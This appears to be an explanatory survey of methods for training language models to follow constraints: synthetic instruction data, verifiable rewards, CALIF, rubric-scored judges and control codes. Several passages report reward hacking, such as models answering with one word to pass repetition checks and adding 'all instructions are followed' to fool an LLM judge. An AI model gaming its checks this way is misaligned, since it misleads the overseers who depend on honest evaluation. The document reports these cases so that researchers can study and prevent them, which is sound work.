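2. Detect constraints that it meets. A program that labels parts of speech picks out nouns and verbs, and a random selection of them become keywords, here *Simpson*, *information*, *prosecutor* and *ignore*. Another program suggests substitutes. *Overlook* becomes an allowed alternative to *ignore*, and *message*, which does not occur in the sentence, becomes a forbidden word. A word counter places the sentence in the band from 10 to 15 words.
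3. Put the constraints into words with a template: write something with these keywords, *ignore* or *overlook* among them, but without *message*. Several templates exist for each kind of constraint, and "and" joins constraints of different kinds.
4. Place the instruction before the sentence.
5. Fine-tune a model to predict the sentence from the instruction.

Labelling sentences by sentiment or style requires a classifier. Zhou and colleagues trained classifiers on labelled texts such as product reviews, ran them on sentences from the web, and kept only the sentences that the classifiers labelled with high confidence. A sentence with no clear sentiment therefore gets no sentiment instruction.

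Bayes' rule explains why we can train a model by starting with sentences and working backwards to the constraints. Picking a sentence from the web samples from a prior p(y), and labelling it samples a constraint from p(c | y). A model that learns to predict the sentence from the constraint is therefore learning p(y | c), without anyone having to compute the sum over all possible texts that makes exact conditioning so hard. The accuracy of the labels limits how well this works. If the classifier mistakes sarcasm for praise, the model learns that sarcasm is a way to be positive.

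Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 11-billion-parameter T0. They report making one million training pairs for each of five categories (keywords, syntax, meaning, style and length), but their appendix gives one million single-constraint examples in total, plus another million that combine two to five constraints. Half of the training examples began with five solved examples, so the model learned to work with or without them.

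InstructCTG included the required keywords 97.5% of the time. NeuroLogic decoding, which leaves the model unchanged and searches during generation for text containing the keywords, succeeded 97.9% of the time but was more than four times slower. The larger difference was in fluency. Measured by a separate language model, InstructCTG's sentences had a perplexity of 12.6 and NeuroLogic's 21.8 (lower is better). Perplexity is a weak measure of quality, but the sample outputs show the same difference. Asked to use *I*, *time*, *television* and *game*, NeuroLogic produced "I watch television and play game for a time." InstructCTG produced "I enjoy watching television and playing video games in my free time." InstructCTG has the keywords from the start and can build a sentence around them, while NeuroLogic has to fit them into the text of a model that wasn't given them.

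Most of these instructions are only to write "something" with certain properties, whereas the customer notice has to convey particular facts. In a smaller test closer to the customer notice, Zhou and colleagues trained InstructCTG to paraphrase a question using a given keyword. InstructCTG included the keyword 96.1% of the time, compared with 96.5% for NeuroLogic. It scored 57.4 on ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases an output shares with a human-written reference, while NeuroLogic scored 48.5.

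### Why words help with new constraints

Zhou and colleagues tested InstructCTG on three constraints left out of its training: humour, politeness and political slant. The table compares its success rates with those of a model trained on the constraint being tested.

| Version | Humour and politeness | Political slant |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the constraint itself | 88.1% | 84.7% |
| InstructCTG, with a few solved examples | 87.3% | 83.4% |
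| InstructCTG, without solved examples | 83.1% | 79.8% |
| InstructCTG, constraints not put into words | 65.1% | 67.7% |

When the constraints were not put into words, scores fell 22 points on the unseen styles but only about two, from 90.6% to 88.4%, on styles in the training data. We would expect this if the model takes the meaning of a constraint from its words. A bare label for formality works about as well as a sentence because thousands of training examples show what the label means. There are no such examples for a politeness label, but the instruction "Write something polite" does not need them because the model saw the word "polite" in many contexts during pretraining. The model only has to learn from instruction tuning that the property named after "write something" should appear in the output.

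The result was similar for length. A version of InstructCTG trained on every category except length still produced text within the requested five-word range 82% of the time, and 88% when given solved examples. The original T0 did so 65% of the time.

Part of the gap could instead come from the format, because T0 had already been trained on instructions in ordinary English, which look like worded constraints but not like bare labels. The T0 paper leaves open why prompts help models generalise, because earlier experiments had cast doubt on how much the meaning of a prompt matters. Training InstructCTG with fluent but misleading instructions would help to separate the two explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not try this.

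The unseen constraints were also fairly close to the trained ones. InstructCTG had been trained on formality and avoiding offensive language, which are both similar to politeness. A classifier, not a person, checked whether each output was polite or funny. The training texts were single sentences, and the length examples stopped at 60 words. When Zhou and colleagues asked for 100 to 105 words, success fell from 100% to 97%, and a model trained on length alone fell to 91%. These results are encouraging, but they give little evidence about whether a report of several pages would keep a given tone. T0 is also far weaker than current models, which have been trained on many more kinds of instruction, so fewer constraints are new to them.

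Developers can turn a label into a written instruction without any further training. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes a small model for voice assistants with an on/off setting called conversational mode. When it is on, the software adds a sentence to the system prompt asking for concise replies without much formatting.

### How developers make instruction data now

Few companies publish their instruction data. One of the fullest accounts of such data is *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI. The institute is a non-profit that releases its training data with its models. The models' developers make examples with constraints in the opposite order to InstructCTG. They start with a prompt, add constraints that code can check, and have another model, QwQ-32B, write the responses. A program tests each response, and only those that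 pass go into the training data.

This is the same rejection sampling that the internet provider used on its drafts, but done before training. The developers generate the failed drafts only once, and the model learns to produce passing text at the first attempt. But a prompt drops out if every response to it fails, so the hardest constraints may end up with the fewest examples.

The version of Olmo 3 that answers without a long chain of reasoning was trained on about 2.15 million prompts at this stage. About 137,000 included checkable constraints, and 302,000 came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Another 90,000 came from FLAN, so the rewritten datasets of 2021 are still in use. The developers replaced GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 responses in the older data with responses by GPT-4.1.

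They tested different kinds of training examples by adding up to 100,000 of one kind to a base mix of 100,000 and training an older Olmo model on the result. Examples with constraints raised the score on IFEval, the benchmark of constraints that code can check, from 61.7% to 74.1%, but lowered the score on a coding test from 23.2% to 14.6%. The FLAN examples raised the score on a set of reasoning tasks from 29.5% to 35.0% but did not improve the IFEval score (60.3%). That fits what Ouyang and colleagues found with GPT-3, since training on academic tasks improves a model's performance on those tasks more than its ability to follow the constraints people attach to their requests.

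The comparison stage has changed more. For many of Olmo 3's preference pairs, the developers take one response from a strong model with 32 billion parameters and one from a weak model with 0.6 billion, and assume that the strong model's is better without anyone comparing the two. They then use direct preference optimisation, which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other without a separate reward model.

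The contrast within a preference pair matters more than the quality of the better response. When the developers fine-tuned their reasoning model directly on the strong model's responses, it got worse, but the same responses improved it when each was paired with a worse one. Similarly, pairs chosen by GPT-4.1 from the responses of mostly capable models did not help until the developers made sure the pool included weak models and used the worst response as the rejected one. They also had to correct for length, because preference data tend to favor long answers. Some of that bias may still remain in the model, making it harder to get a notice of 80 to 100 words.

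Preference training had mixed effects on how well the models followed precise constraints. The 32-billion-parameter model that answers without a long chain of reasoning rose from 29.7% to 36.3% on IFBench, another benchmark of such constraints, but its IFEval score barely changed. The reasoning models got slightly worse on both benchmarks. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model fell from 77.9% on IFEval after fine-tuning to 75.9% after preference training, then rose to 88.2% after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which programs check many of the responses. In this last stage the developers dropped the KL penalty that InstructGPT had relied on. They describe this as common practice and saw no sign that it led the model to exploit its rewards or made training unstable. They still limited the size of each update, but without the penalty, Korbak and colleagues' formula for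 the ideal result no longer applies.

Training a model for longer conversations requires a different kind of data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), NVIDIA took opening prompts from public collections of chats, sampled several responses to each from the model GLM-5 and used a reward model to choose the best. A language model then played the user, following strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. In some conversations, the developers deliberately left weaker responses in the earlier turns but trained the model only on the final response, so it learned to answer well after a weak response without learning to write weak responses itself.

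Some methods need no human writers or raters. In Self-Alignment Optimization, described in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a model takes on different personas, writes prompts and responses, and then ranks the responses. This costs little, but nothing outside the model corrects its idea of a good response. If the model misjudges what "calm" means, the mistake would enter the training data, because a program can't catch it the way it can catch a wrong word count. For requirements like this, several developers use written criteria called rubrics. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the makers of GLM-5 defined criteria for chat and role-playing data that include instruction following, creativity and consistency over long dialogues. The survey notes that companies often document these practices only in part, so it is hard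 to tell how closely the training of the leading closed models follows the recipe in *Olmo 3*.

Later training can weaken what instruction tuning has taught. The *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes adapting a model for the United Kingdom. The developers first tried their data on a model of 4 billion parameters, and its IFEval score fell from 88.7% to 86.1%. The score recovered to 88.2% when they mixed in synthetic examples meant to preserve the model's earlier abilities, but they also changed other settings between runs, so the figures don't isolate the effect of those examples. For the full model of 120 billion parameters, they also included some of the original training data and new instruction-following examples, and it followed instructions better than before. If the internet provider fine-tunes a model on its old notices to capture the house style, it should also mix in general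 instruction data, and then test again whether the model keeps to a word limit.

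## Rewarding a model for constraints that a program can check

The programs that test the internet provider's drafts could also help train the model that writes them, through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The last stage of Olmo 3's training used this method. Developers add one or more checkable constraints to a request, sample several responses from the model, and score each one with the programs.

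The usual reward is the share of constraints that the response meets. With n constraints, let vᵢ be 1 if the response meets constraint i and 0 if it does not. Then

r = (1/n) Σ vᵢ

Suppose the provider checks for a length of 80 to 100 words, for each of the two required phrases, and for a final question mark. A notice that fails only the length check earns 0.75.

Most developers now update the model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). It compares each response's reward with the average for responses to the same prompt, then makes above-average responses more probable and below-average ones less probable. The model learns nothing from a prompt if every response gets the same reward, so constraints that it always meets or always breaks are useless for training.

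### Training on the IFBench constraints

The IFBench test came with a training method. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) noticed that models with as few as 2 billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval, while much stronger models scored below 50% on new constraints of the same general type. They concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint.

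To teach a broader skill, "Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following" introduced 29 further kinds of constraint for training, separate from the 58 in the IFBench test. One requires the response to start and end with the same word, and another forbids repeating any word. Each training prompt combined a request from the instruction data for Tülu 3, an earlier family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, with up to six constraints. A list of known conflicts was used to avoid combining constraints that contradict each other. Most runs used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, with 16 responses to each. The reward was a weighted sum of the check results instead of a plain average.

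A Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters improved from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The gain on IFBench matters more because none of its test constraints were in the training data.

Training with five or six constraints per prompt worked better than training with three or fewer, even though IFEval prompts have at most three and IFBench prompts at most two. The model did worse when it trained on sentence limits of 20 to 40 and was tested on limits of 1 to 20 than when the ranges matched. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the matching range, and often better. A developer who wants a model to reliably write notices of 80 to 100 words should therefore train it on many other lengths too.

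The same checks can produce preference pairs for direct preference optimisation. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach by altering one constraint at a time. Each preference pair needs a response that meets every constraint, but the five models that Pyatkin and colleagues sampled produced one only 6% to 26% of the time. On the same prompts and from the same starting model, GRPO reached 89.7% on IFEval and preference optimisation reached 79.7%. The difference was much smaller on IFBench, where GRPO reached 30.6% and preference optimisation 29.3%.

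The training lowered the Tülu model's score from 33.5 to 21.3 on AlpacaEval, which uses an LLM judge to compare answers to ordinary requests. One prompt asked what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit, and required at least 972 words, six highlighted passages and several unrelated keywords. A trained model printed the keywords in bold over and over, without mentioning flowers or profit.

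### Full credit for an empty answer

A program that counts words or searches for keywords doesn't check whether a response answers the request. In October 2026, Yoon and colleagues measured how much this matters by having three LLM judges rate responses to IFBench prompts from 1 to 10 as answers to the request without its constraints. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a strong open-weight model, scored 9.33 on one request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, the model answered "No. 0 1 2 3 4". This response earned full credit on IFBench, but its quality score was only 2.00.

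All the leading models in the comparison answered the plain requests well but did worse when constraints were added. The models that met the most constraints tended to lose the most quality.

Some IFBench constraints, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, would make anyone's answer worse, so a drop in quality is not always the model's fault. Stronger evidence comes from training runs by Yoon and colleagues, who used the reward r and 95,373 prompts released with IFBench. They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with and without reasoning before the answer, and the 8-billion-parameter Tülu model. Quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96, while average constraint satisfaction on IFBench rose from 26.98% to 44.93%.

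Quality fell by 2.05 points on average when a model had failed the constraints before training and passed them afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points when the model had passed both times. The difficulty of the constraints cannot explain this second drop, because the model had already met the same constraints with a better answer.

For example, one prompt asked for an explanation of a piece of Python code in which no word appeared more than five times. The original model described what the code did and met the constraint. After training, the model answered only "config". Both answers earn a reward of 1, so the reward does not favor the explanation. Short answers are also more likely to meet this constraint, because a one-word answer cannot repeat a word too often. Quality fell most on constraints about words, where the models had performed worst before training and where their answers became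 much shorter.

This is reward hacking, and it may also affect published models. Olmo 3's developers saw no sign of it, but Yoon and colleagues found that three Olmo 3 models met more constraints but answered the requests less well after the reinforcement learning stage than before it. That stage also covered other tasks, so the constraint reward may not have caused the whole decline.

The reward stands in for p(c | y, x) in the Bayes identity and leaves out p(y | x). A stronger KL penalty limits the loss of quality, but mostly by preventing the model from learning. With the smallest Qwen3 model, a penalty strong enough to keep quality at its original 3.98 left constraint satisfaction at 23.00%, barely above the initial 22.22%.

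### CALIF and its three regions

To repair this, Yoon and colleagues added the missing factor to the reward for the same small model, as a bonus that grew with the average probability of the response's tokens given the request alone. Quality fell to 1.91, below the 2.16 from rewarding constraints alone. The average response grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 71% to 18%.

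The model had learned to repeat phrases, because a phrase that has already appeared several times becomes very probable, and each repetition then raises the average.

The proposed method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), therefore rewards a range of likelihoods instead of the highest one. Before training, the original model writes two responses for each prompt, one to the request with its constraints and one to the request alone. It then computes the average log-probability per token of each response, given only the request. This average is ℓ₀ for the constrained response and ℓ₁ for the unconstrained one. Usually ℓ₀ is lower, because the constraints move the text away from what the model would naturally write.

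During training, each new response gets a value ℓ in the same way, and its reward depends on where ℓ falls:

- Below ℓ₀, the reward is r. The response may fit the request less well than the original model's attempt, so it gets no bonus.
- From ℓ₀ to ℓ₁, the reward is r + α, provided that the response meets at least one constraint. The main experiments set α to 0.1.
- Above ℓ₁, the reward is 0. The response is more predictable than a natural answer, which may mean that it is repetitive.

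If ℓ₀ is higher than ℓ₁, no response gets a bonus, and the reward is r up to ℓ₁ and 0 above it.

Suppose ℓ₀ is −1.5 and ℓ₁ is −0.9. Here is the calculation for four possible responses to the internet provider's request, which has four program checks.

| Response | r | ℓ | CALIF reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A proper notice of 84 words | 1 | −1.2 | 1 + 0.1 = 1.1 |
| A proper notice of 77 words | 0.75 | −1.1 | 0.75 + 0.1 = 0.85 |
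| The required phrases among 80 random words, with a question mark | 1 | −6.0 | 1 |
| "planned maintenance service credit" 21 times, with a question mark | 1 | −0.3 | 0 |

Under the plain reward, the average is 0.94, and only the 77-word notice scores below it. GRPO would make that useful draft less probable and both kinds of nonsense more probable. Under CALIF, the average is 0.74. Both proper notices now score above the average, and the repeated phrase scores far below it. The random words still get a higher reward than the 77-word notice, because breaking one constraint lowers the reward by 0.25 and the bonus adds only 0.1. CALIF gives a relevant answer an advantage over an irrelevant one that meets the same constraints, but it does not penalize irrelevance itself.

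This prevented the loss of quality in the experiments. Averaged over the five settings, CALIF left quality at 4.59, slightly above the original 4.51, but it raised constraint satisfaction by only 7.66 points, from 26.98% to 34.64%, instead of 17.95 points.

Both limits are necessary, as the results for the smallest model without reasoning show:

| Training reward | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Average tokens |
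|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 22.22% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Constraints only | 41.44% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Constraints and direct likelihood bonus | 36.78% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.00% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.67% | 3.51 | 780 |
| CALIF | 28.78% | 4.01 | 550 |

CALIF's smaller gain in constraint satisfaction may be more useful. On three other benchmarks, which also score meaning and usefulness, CALIF beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on constraints alone beat them in only 14. Some of the extra constraint satisfaction from training on constraints alone therefore seems to have little value beyond passing the programs' checks.

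CALIF needs no additional model. It requires two responses per prompt before training and at most one extra scoring pass per response during training. But its standard for a natural answer comes from the original model, so if that model answers the plain request badly, CALIF does little to improve the answer.

Another approach rewards quality directly. Pyatkin and colleagues used a general reward model to score each response that had earned some reward from the constraint checks, adding 1 if the score was above a threshold and subtracting 0.5 otherwise. The Tülu model's AlpacaEval score stayed at 31.6, close to its original 33.5, but its IFBench score rose only to 30%. Yoon and colleagues also tested a 30-billion-parameter LLM judge as the source of the bonus. Training the Tülu model with this judge produced slightly better answers than training it with CALIF (5.43 against 5.23), but the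 answers met fewer constraints (26.9% against 29.8%). It also required running a second model throughout training.

### Rubrics scored by an LLM judge

None of these repairs gives the model feedback on which part of the request it neglected. A rubric can, because it has a separate criterion for each part. For an invitation to a child's dragon-themed party, one criterion might be that a friendly dragon seems to be speaking, and another that the invitation forbids green costumes. An LLM judge then decides whether the response meets each criterion.

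*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,645 prompts with rubrics written by experts, and a training method called RIFL. Experts could not write a rubric for every training prompt, so the researchers trained one model to write rubrics and another to judge responses against them. A response earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. After training, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion on 58.1% of AdvancedIF prompts, up from 51.4%. The model's IFEval score rose only from 89.9% to 90.0%.

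The main drawback is the human labour required. The rubric writer learned from thousands of expert rubrics, and the judge from about 19,000 prompts. Training raised the judge's agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728 on the F1 scale, where 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 0.723 without this training, so a developer who can afford to run a strong judge may not need to train one.

Using a judge also gives the model a new way to cheat. Early in the project, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which led the judge to pass responses that should have failed. He and colleagues report that they stopped this by adding two criteria to every rubric, one requiring that the response contain no self-evaluation and the other that its final sentence be complete.

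Researchers differ on whether to give partial credit. He and colleagues found that Maverick reached 53.6% when rewarded for the share of criteria it met, as in r, and 58.1% with an all-or-nothing reward. However, partial credit did better on multi-turn conversations, one of the test's three categories. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) used partial credit to train a Qwen3 model of 4 billion parameters on about 900 tasks, each with 10 to 40 expert criteria. The share of criteria the model met on unseen tasks rose from 57.9% to 73.4%.

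The number of criteria may explain the difference. A model that meets each criterion 57.9% of the time would meet all of 19 independent criteria about three times in 100,000. An all-or-nothing reward would almost always be 0, so GRPO would rarely have different rewards to compare. Maverick already met every criterion on about half of the AdvancedIF prompts, so it could learn from the all-or-nothing reward.

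The small model also improved on AdvancedIF, from 28.2% to 36.6%. That test is not fully independent, because Surge AI, the company behind ComplexConstraints, also supplied the experts who wrote the AdvancedIF rubrics. The result comes from a single training run.

Better judges reduce cheating but do not eliminate it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models on medical and scientific questions and had three stronger models check the judge's decisions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on medical questions, all three checkers agreed in rejecting 39% of the newly credited criteria early in training and 65% by the end. With a better judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%.

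Even with the better judge, the rubrics missed faults in the answers. When the three strong models compared medical answers, they chose the trained model's on 85.8% of prompts with the rubrics, but the original model's on 78.4% without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the rubrics was for including something, such as a fact or a warning, and only 9% was for avoiding faults. These comparisons didn't test writing constraints, but a rubric for a customer notice could have the same weakness if it listed ten facts to mention and never penalised padding.

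Developers can combine checks by programs with checks by an LLM judge. Peng and colleagues average the results of the two. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes a similar mixture for 13,000 conversations. Programs check for things like forbidden words, and a judge checks whether the response respects a preference stated several turns earlier. Rufus-Air's developers include only criteria that a response must meet, because optional ones made the reward noisier and encouraged longer answers.

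### Constraints tied to sections of a document

In a long document, a judge also has to find the passage that a criterion concerns. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by attaching each constraint to one section. A typical task supplies a topic and an outline. In an article on the ice hockey world championships with three headings, the history section might have to describe the first tournament, use the word "tournament" at least three times and be in German. A program checks the language and how often the word appears, and an LLM judge that sees only that section checks the content.

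The reward gives 10% of its weight to following the outline. Software generates the tasks from Wikipedia topics, so the method needs no expert rubrics. The training set contains 34,258 examples.

Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on these tasks and, separately, on the IFBench training constraints. Under the IFBench constraints, the median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 after 180 training steps and to 18 after 390. One prompt asked for a chapter of an alternate history of the Chinese revolution of 1911 that repeated no word more than four times. The model answered "China" and received full credit. Under LIFT, the median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words.

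The table gives the change in each score after 180 steps, in percentage points.

| Test | IFBench training constraints | LIFT |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | +5.2 | +1.1 |
| IFBench | +16.0 | +0.8 |
| LIFT's own test | +2.8 | +39.9 |
| AdvancedIF | −1.8 | +0.9 |
| ComplexBench | −0.8 | +0.3 |

LIFT barely improved the model on the last two tests, though it did not harm it. Its large gain came on a test with the same kind of task, scoring rule and judge as the training, so some of that gain may not carry over to other work. A developer who mainly needs exact formats or word counts would get little from it.

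The content requirements seem to do more than the sections to prevent reward hacking. A version of LIFT without outlines, which applied every constraint to the whole response, also kept answers from collapsing. Dividing the document into sections mainly helps the judge. When the judge, Gemma-4-31B, was given the full prompt and response, it approved 292 of 305 test passages, although people had found 78 of them faulty. Its F1 score rose from 0.54 to 0.73 when it was given only the relevant passage.

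It still approved 45 of the 78 faulty passages. A model can also exploit the scoring rule to some extent, because the 90% share covers program checks as well as content. If a task has equal numbers of each, a response that passes every program check and fails every content check still earns at least 0.45. The method needs a separate call to the judge for each content constraint in each response. Goldstein and colleagues suggest training a better judge with the method from *AdvancedIF*, but this would take far more human labels than the 305 they collected.

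## Training a model on control codes

A control code is a fixed label, attached to many of a model's training texts, that replaces the words an instruction would use to state a requirement. In 2019, Keskar and colleagues were the first to demonstrate control codes on a large scale with CTRL, a model of 1.63 billion parameters trained on 140 GB of text.

They took the codes from the origin of each text, so nobody had to label anything by hand. Books from Project Gutenberg got the code Books, Amazon reviews got Reviews, and posts from a Reddit forum for scary stories got Horror. They cut the text into sequences of 256 or 512 tokens and put the code for the source at the head of each one. Training minimises

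L = −Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁, c)

where xᵢ is the i-th token of a sequence, c is its code, and the sum runs over every token in the training data. This is the ordinary loss for next-token prediction with c added to the condition. Suppose that after "The case is very" the model would give "flimsy" a probability of 0.001 without a code and 0.02 with the code Reviews. The loss on that token falls from 6.9 to 3.9. Whenever a code helps to predict the text, training rewards the model for using it, and that is how the code comes to have an effect.

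### What CTRL's codes did

Given the code Horror and the opening words "A knife", CTRL generated a scene with a scream in it. Given the code Reviews and the same opening words, it generated "A knife is a tool and this one does the job well." The Reviews code can take a second code, a rating from 1.0 to 5.0. With no opening words, a rating of 5.0 produced praise for a hair product, and 1.0 produced a complaint about a flimsy case and a screen protector that didn't fit.

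For ordinary web pages, the control code was the page's URL, and CTRL also responded to made-up URLs. Changing only the year in a made-up news URL changed which American president appeared in the article.

Codes can also work in combinations that never appeared in the training data. Keskar and colleagues put the code for a diet forum in front of the template for translation, and CTRL wrote alternating English and German sentences about losing weight. Each sentence followed on from the last. This coherence probably came from the diet posts, which ran over several lines, since the translation data consisted of shuffled single lines.

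These samples are selected and come without success rates. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) includes CTRL in a table of sentiment results, where its control looks weak. After a neutral opening, GPT-2 without any control continued positively 50% of the time. CTRL did so 62% of the time when steered towards positive text and 38% when steered towards negative. After a negative opening, steering CTRL towards positive text worked only 19% of the time. A code at the start of a sequence is one piece of evidence about what comes next, and the opening sentence can outweigh it.

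### Tracing a text back to a code

Each source code stands for one part of the training data, so CTRL can also estimate which part a given text most resembles. Bayes' rule gives

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) × p(c)

The model supplies p(x | c), the probability of the text under each code, but researchers must choose the prior p(c). Keskar and colleagues first set it to each source's share of the training data. This favoured large sources too heavily, so they gave every code the same prior.

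Suppose there are only three codes and the text is a sentence about cutting carbohydrates. The numbers below are invented.

| Code | p(x given c) | Share of data | p(c given x), equal priors | p(c given x), priors by share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 6 × 10⁻¹² | 6% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Diet | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 4% | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Wikipedia | 1 × 10⁻¹² | 90% | 0.10 | 0.65 |

If all sources have equal priors, the fitness forum ranks first. If each source's prior is its share of the training data, Wikipedia ranks first only because it supplies so much of the data. For the real sentence "Carbs are your enemy when you want to get lean.", CTRL ranked forums on fitness, weight loss and the keto diet highest.

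Keskar and colleagues warn that the ranking describes correlations and does not measure truth. In their examples, "Global warming is a lie" and "Global warming is a real phenomenon", both without a full stop, had the same top two sources, a forum for simple explanations and a forum about science. Adding a full stop to the first sentence moved forums for unpopular opinions and conspiracy theories to the top. Anyone using the method to find where a claim came from should therefore try several versions of the sentence. Even a stable ranking would identify only a kind of source, not a particular document.

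### Labels for quality

A code can also record how good a text is. Base models learn to produce insults, private data and bad code because their training text contains them. Developers can filter such text out, but then the model learns nothing from it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) kept the bad text and labelled it.

For one task, they scored every sentence with a classifier for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language. They put a "good" token before each sentence whose toxicity score was low enough and a "bad" token before the rest, then trained the model on both. At generation time, they prompted the model with the "good" token and blocked it from producing either token. They left 1% of sentences without a token so the model could still handle ordinary text.

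Because a threshold decides the label, "good" acts as a hard constraint, and the target is ordinary text without the bad sentences. Filtering has nearly the same target, but a model trained with labels can still learn grammar and facts from the sentences it should not imitate.

The models were small, with 124 million parameters, and were trained on 3.32 billion tokens of text. Over 4,096 samples, the average toxicity score was 0.0141 with standard training and 0.0011 with labels. Korbak and colleagues also tested two other tasks, avoiding personal information and following the style guide for Python code, and compared labels with four other ways of using the scores. On toxicity, labels gave the best balance between clean output and general ability. On the other two tasks, no other method beat them on both. However, filtering produced Python that followed the style guide more closely, and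 it did better on a test of whether generated programs work.

Labels reduced leaks of personal information more when they were present from the start of training. A model trained with labels throughout produced 0.0013 items of personal information per character, compared with 0.0018 when labels were introduced for only the second half of training and 0.0023 when they were introduced for only the last tenth. Labels from the start also held up better against prompts designed to draw out personal information. It took ten rounds of searching for such prompts to make that model leak as much as the late-labelled one did after a single round. But its scores were still rising after ten rounds, so the labels had only slowed the search. The program that labelled the training text also scored the output, so these figures would not include any faults it cannot detect.

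Quark applies the same idea to an already trained model and repeats it. The model writes continuations, a reward function scores them, and a program sorts them into five groups of equal size, each with its own reward token. The model then trains on all five groups, with a KL penalty to keep it near the original. In the next round, it writes with the top token in front of the prompt, which adds better samples to the pool, and the program sorts the pool again. The top token therefore marks the best fifth of all samples so far, a standard that rises with each round.

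Lu and colleagues used Quark to make GPT-2 less toxic. The chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.520 to 0.035, while perplexity rose only from 11.3 to 12.5. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, reached 0.044 with a perplexity of 14.3. Human raters saw no difference in toxicity between Quark and PPO on these prompts, judging each less toxic than the other in 12% of comparisons. In the sentiment test, Quark gave neutral openings a positive continuation 95% of the time, compared with 62% for CTRL. Quark was trained with the same classifier that scored this test, but people also judged its text more positive than CTRL's in 46% of comparisons and less positive in only 12%.

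### SteerLM and settings from 0 to 9

"Good" and "bad" give the user nothing to adjust. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *SteerLM*, replaced them with seven attributes, including quality, humour and toxicity, each on a scale from 0 to 9. Training has four steps:

1. Train a model to predict the attribute scores of a response, using about 48,800 conversations that people had rated.
2. Use it to score the responses in other datasets, and to replace the human scores, which vary from rater to rater.
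3. Fine-tune a base model to predict each response from its prompt and its scores, which appear as text such as "quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9".
4. Ask the new model for responses of quality 9, score what it actually writes, and fine-tune again on those responses with their actual scores.

The last step corrects the labels. If the target is 9 and the model produces a 6, the response goes back into training labeled as a 6.

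GPT-4 judged the models' responses to 80 prompts relative to ChatGPT 3.5's. A 43-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on the rated conversations without their scores reached 79.7% of ChatGPT's total. Adding the human scores raised this to 96.2%, and the full SteerLM method reached 104.2%. The gain from adding the scores is the most informative result because the conversations were the same. The scores let the model distinguish good responses from bad ones instead of imitating both alike. The small lead over ChatGPT is less informative because GPT-4 tends to prefer long answers, and SteerLM's were about 60% longer.

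Higher settings produced more of an attribute, but not in even steps. On 100 prompts chosen to provoke bad answers, the average toxicity score was 0.063 at a toxicity setting of 0, and 0.086, 0.096 and 0.104 at settings of 3, 6 and 9. More than half of the rise came between 0 and 3. With humour set to 9, the model told a joke when asked for one, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any. A user who wants "a little humour" would have to find the right number by trial and error. A setting that raises toxicity could also obviously be abused, and Dong and colleagues suggest letting most users set only some of the attributes.

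*HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies another weakness of the original method, which does nothing to make a response match the requested scores. Its revised version samples several responses to a request and trains the model towards the distribution implied by the scores. Results can also depend heavily on how the scores are produced. *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (2024) reports very high perplexity for its own dialogue version of SteerLM, which used GPT-3.5 as the scorer and improvised conversions into numbers. That version differed from the original in several ways, so the result is more a warning about implementation than a fair test of the method.

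### Labels in recent pretraining

Since 2025, researchers have returned to CTRL's use of web addresses, this time to make training more efficient. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's site name in front of it for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 on ten benchmarks. Standard training averaged 55.7 on the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7. The final stage without site names is essential for ordinary use, because a model trained with them throughout scored only 50.3 when they were missing.

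The site names still steered the finished model. On a test of common sense, its score rose from 54.7% to 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and fell to 53.6% with the address of a forum known for offensive posts. Gao and colleagues then replaced every site name with a random string and got the same benchmark average of 56.7. The model therefore learns faster because the labels mark which documents belong together, regardless of the words in them. An invented address, however, can steer the model only if the model uses the words in the address, since a random string for a new site would carry no information.

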